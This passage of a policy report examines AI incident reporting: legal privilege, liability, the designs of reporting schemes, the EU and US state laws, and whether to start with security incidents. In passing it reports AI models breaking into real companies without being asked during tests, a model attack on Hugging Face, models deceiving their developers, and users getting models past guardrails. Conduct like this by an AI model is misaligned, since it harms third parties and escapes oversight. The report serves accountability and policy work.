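The percentages above are individual recollections that nobody checked against case files. Woods and colleagues recruited partly through contacts and cold emails, and did not record how many people refused. But they reached 70 per cent of the law firms and 65 per cent of the investigation firms that had more than two partnerships with insurers. The lawyers were also describing their own advice, and investigators, insurers and regulators confirmed that written reports had become hard to get.

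The interviews can't show that companies became less secure as a result. Most lawyers believed clients were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, though a sizeable minority disagreed. Technical staff said a written report helps a security department get money for repairs. But some lawyers said investigators' recommendations were often obvious, or were attempts to sell the investigators' own products.

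Lawyers still recommend this arrangement. In June 2026 the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider hiring investigators through a lawyer to help keep the findings confidential. Nobody seems to have done similar interviews about AI failures, but the investigators will often be the same firms, including CrowdStrike.

These findings make McGregor's advice to companies look risky. He suggests that they collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn those incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Putting lawyers between the failure and the engineers after a breach has often led companies to write less down. McGregor admits that the arrangement needs careful design. Even if it works, it may improve the company's products without outsiders learning anything.

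#### Whether reporting invites lawsuits

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), two policy specialists disagreed about whether reporting to a federal database would increase companies' risk of litigation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that it could. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants such a database, argued that it would reduce the risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents and improved could prove it had acted reasonably.

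A written record of a security problem helps a company in court if the company fixed the problem and hurts it if it didn't. The company usually has to decide whether to write the record before it knows how quickly it will make the fix. Woods and colleagues note that few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits and that many of those settle before discovery. They suggest that insurers start by asking for written findings in low-profile cases, where the legal risk is small.

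### Three ways to collect reports

Reporting schemes mostly follow one of three designs:

| | Confidential and voluntary | Mandatory | Open publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Anyone involved, or member companies | Companies named in the law | Anyone, including victims and journalists |
| To whom | A neutral body or a closed group | A public authority | Everybody |
| Protection for the reporter | Names removed, sometimes no penalty | Often secrecy, seldom protection from lawsuits | Usually none |
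| What the public sees | Anonymised reports, or nothing | Often only totals | Whatever the publisher includes |

US aviation has the best-known confidential reporting scheme. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to NASA, which runs the scheme but has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names and adds the report to a public database. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

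The aviation scheme works partly because pilots mostly fear the regulator, and the regulator can promise leniency. AI companies also fear lawsuits from customers and victims, and legislators, not a regulator, would have to remove the right to sue. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a "safe harbour", which would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

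Stronger secrecy can hurt people whose data a careless company has lost, because they may need its records to prove their case. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore want to keep investigators' work after an attack confidential, whether or not a lawyer hired them, but also require the hacked company to disclose specified evidence and analysis. For the bank's chatbot, these rules might protect engineers' frank discussion of a leak while requiring the bank to state what leaked and how. The list of required facts would be hard to write, since anything left off it could stay hidden.

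#### Sharing within a closed group

Other confidential schemes circulate reports among companies. Many industries have information-sharing centres where members warn each other about attacks. MITRE runs a similar scheme for AI incidents, removing identifying details before passing reports to contributors. Members can fix problems sooner, but outsiders don't see the reports, so they can't count the incidents.

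AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a further agreement through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but it is unclear how the companies use it. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests might have counted as an exploitable flaw, but OpenAI says it learned of its own case from Irregular.

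#### Why voluntary reports are hard to count

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. In healthcare, voluntary schemes missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Transport has investigation boards that establish causes and recommend changes. Dixon and Frase conclude that AI needs mandatory reports for specified incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a channel for the public. They also call for shared definitions, and for an independent investigator for the worst cases.

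This would improve the evidence, but the three kinds of report still couldn't be combined into a failure rate. If 50 banks must report every leaked balance and 500 shops can choose whether to report their leaks, the banks will probably look worse even if their chatbots are safer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine schemes from safety-critical industries, treats enforcement, anonymity and the inclusion of near misses as separate design choices. Anyone comparing totals from two schemes would need to check that the schemes match on all three.

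Companies with good safety records might gain from a public count of failures. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

### What the laws require

The United States has no broad legal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. The main duties come from the European Union and a few states. As of early December 2026 they stand as follows:

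| Law | Start date | Who must report | Deadline | Must a hired tester report? | Will outsiders see the reports? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The developer | "Without undue delay" | No | No general duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | Only anonymised totals, from 2027 |
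| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The developer | 72 hours | No | Exempt from the state's public-records law |
| US bill H.R. 9333 | Not law | Voluntary at first | – | Apparently not | Unclear |

Illinois, whose audit rule begins in 2028, will also require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027.

None of these laws requires a testing firm to report what it finds. If Irregular discovers that a client's model has broken into a company, any duty to tell the authorities falls on the client. But California lets members of the public send in reports, so a tester could report that way if its contract allowed.

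#### Europe's first test

The EU rules cover "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its models' attack on Hugging Face. The office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that the law may not cover future attacks. Fischer and Presta cite that paper for the view that the law arguably didn't cover this attack. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

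A separate EU rule would require makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as loan scoring. A bank's customer-service chatbot would usually fall outside these rules.

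#### Thresholds that the 2026 break-ins didn't reach

The state laws set a high threshold and apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Losing control of a model, or having it stolen, counts only if someone dies or is injured. California's definition is essentially the same but also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

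GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says California officials stated that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta found no AI break-in so far that clearly would. The break-ins during Irregular's tests caused no known deaths or injuries, so they would almost certainly not count. California's first annual summary could therefore report no incidents for a year in which models from four leading developers broke into real companies. A count of zero would reflect the narrow definition of an incident and would not be evidence of a low failure rate.

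These laws don't cover most businesses that use AI. If a bank's chatbot leaks a customer's balance, ordinary privacy law may apply. The EU's data protection law, for example, generally gives the bank 72 hours to notify the regulator. But the regulator might file the case with other data breaches, so someone looking for AI failures might never find it.

GovAI, a research organisation, proposes changes that would make reporting schemes cover more of what testers see. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data. Without that requirement, a company could reduce its legal risk by deleting transcripts before anyone searches them. Outside investigators would examine the most serious cases, and GovAI suggests trying out a safe harbour to encourage early and candid reports.

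#### What federal officials have done

H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, would define terms ranging from vulnerabilities and hazards to catastrophes, and create a path towards federal incident reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over its definitions and thresholds. He says it would start with voluntary measures, so no one would have to report at first, and he doesn't say how much the public would see.

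The White House has moved faster than Congress. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, a new presidential task force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government, according to Hoefer. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Six companies had already signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits.

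At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law clearly requiring companies to report break-ins by their models. Michael's process may get information to officials quickly, but it is unlikely to make much of that information public because a defence official designed it.

### Security incidents first, or all harms

McGregor advises governments to begin by collecting reports of AI security incidents. Governments already collect reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies broadly accept that sharing this information protects everyone. Government records of injuries caused by products may help people sue powerful companies, so schemes that collect them meet more resistance. Once officials have experience with security cases, they could extend the system to other harms.

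McGregor made a similar case at a NIST workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. His slides separate attacks on AI systems from deliberate misuse and from accidents. They describe AI security as "technically and bureaucratically hard, but commercially simpler". They also treat some misuse as a security matter, because a user who gets a hosted model to do something its guardrails should prevent has in effect breached a defence.

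One slide lists open questions for NIST, such as which kinds of incident to cover, which facts every report should include and which terms to use. Later slides cover estimating current trends from incomplete reports, which McGregor considers possible but "super hard". This is one speaker's agenda, so it doesn't show that the workshop agreed on anything.

A reporting scheme that started with security, and so covered only attacks, would miss many cases of harm. In Kumar and colleagues' agent registry, 47 per cent of the cases of real harm had no attacker. Such a scheme would also miss biased loan advice and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

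Even the break-ins during Irregular's tests might not count as security incidents under the definition in McGregor's slides, which requires the AI system to be the target. The AI systems were the attackers, and nobody had asked them to attack real companies, so the cases look more like accidents. But the hacked companies would have called them security incidents. A government that follows McGregor's advice should therefore count attacks by AI systems as well as attacks on them.

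Dixon and Frase argue that a reporting scheme should cover all harms from the start, with common definitions, because data from separate schemes is hard to combine later. McGregor replies that security and safety specialists need different information, and that forcing one group's methods on the other slows adoption. For example, a security team wants to know how an attacker got in, while someone studying biased loan advice needs to know how the system treated thousands of applicants.

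McGregor's order seems more likely to produce a working scheme soon. But the scheme could easily stop at the first stage, because companies that accept security reporting may still oppose anything that helps people sue them. A law could reduce that risk by setting a date for the scheme to cover other harms.

Governments could also start with the AI systems they use themselves, as McGregor suggests in his slides. If a city's benefits chatbot gives wrong answers, the city can count the mistakes from the transcripts without relying on the supplier's goodwill, provided their contract allows this. But the city can also be sued, so its lawyers may advise against writing a report.
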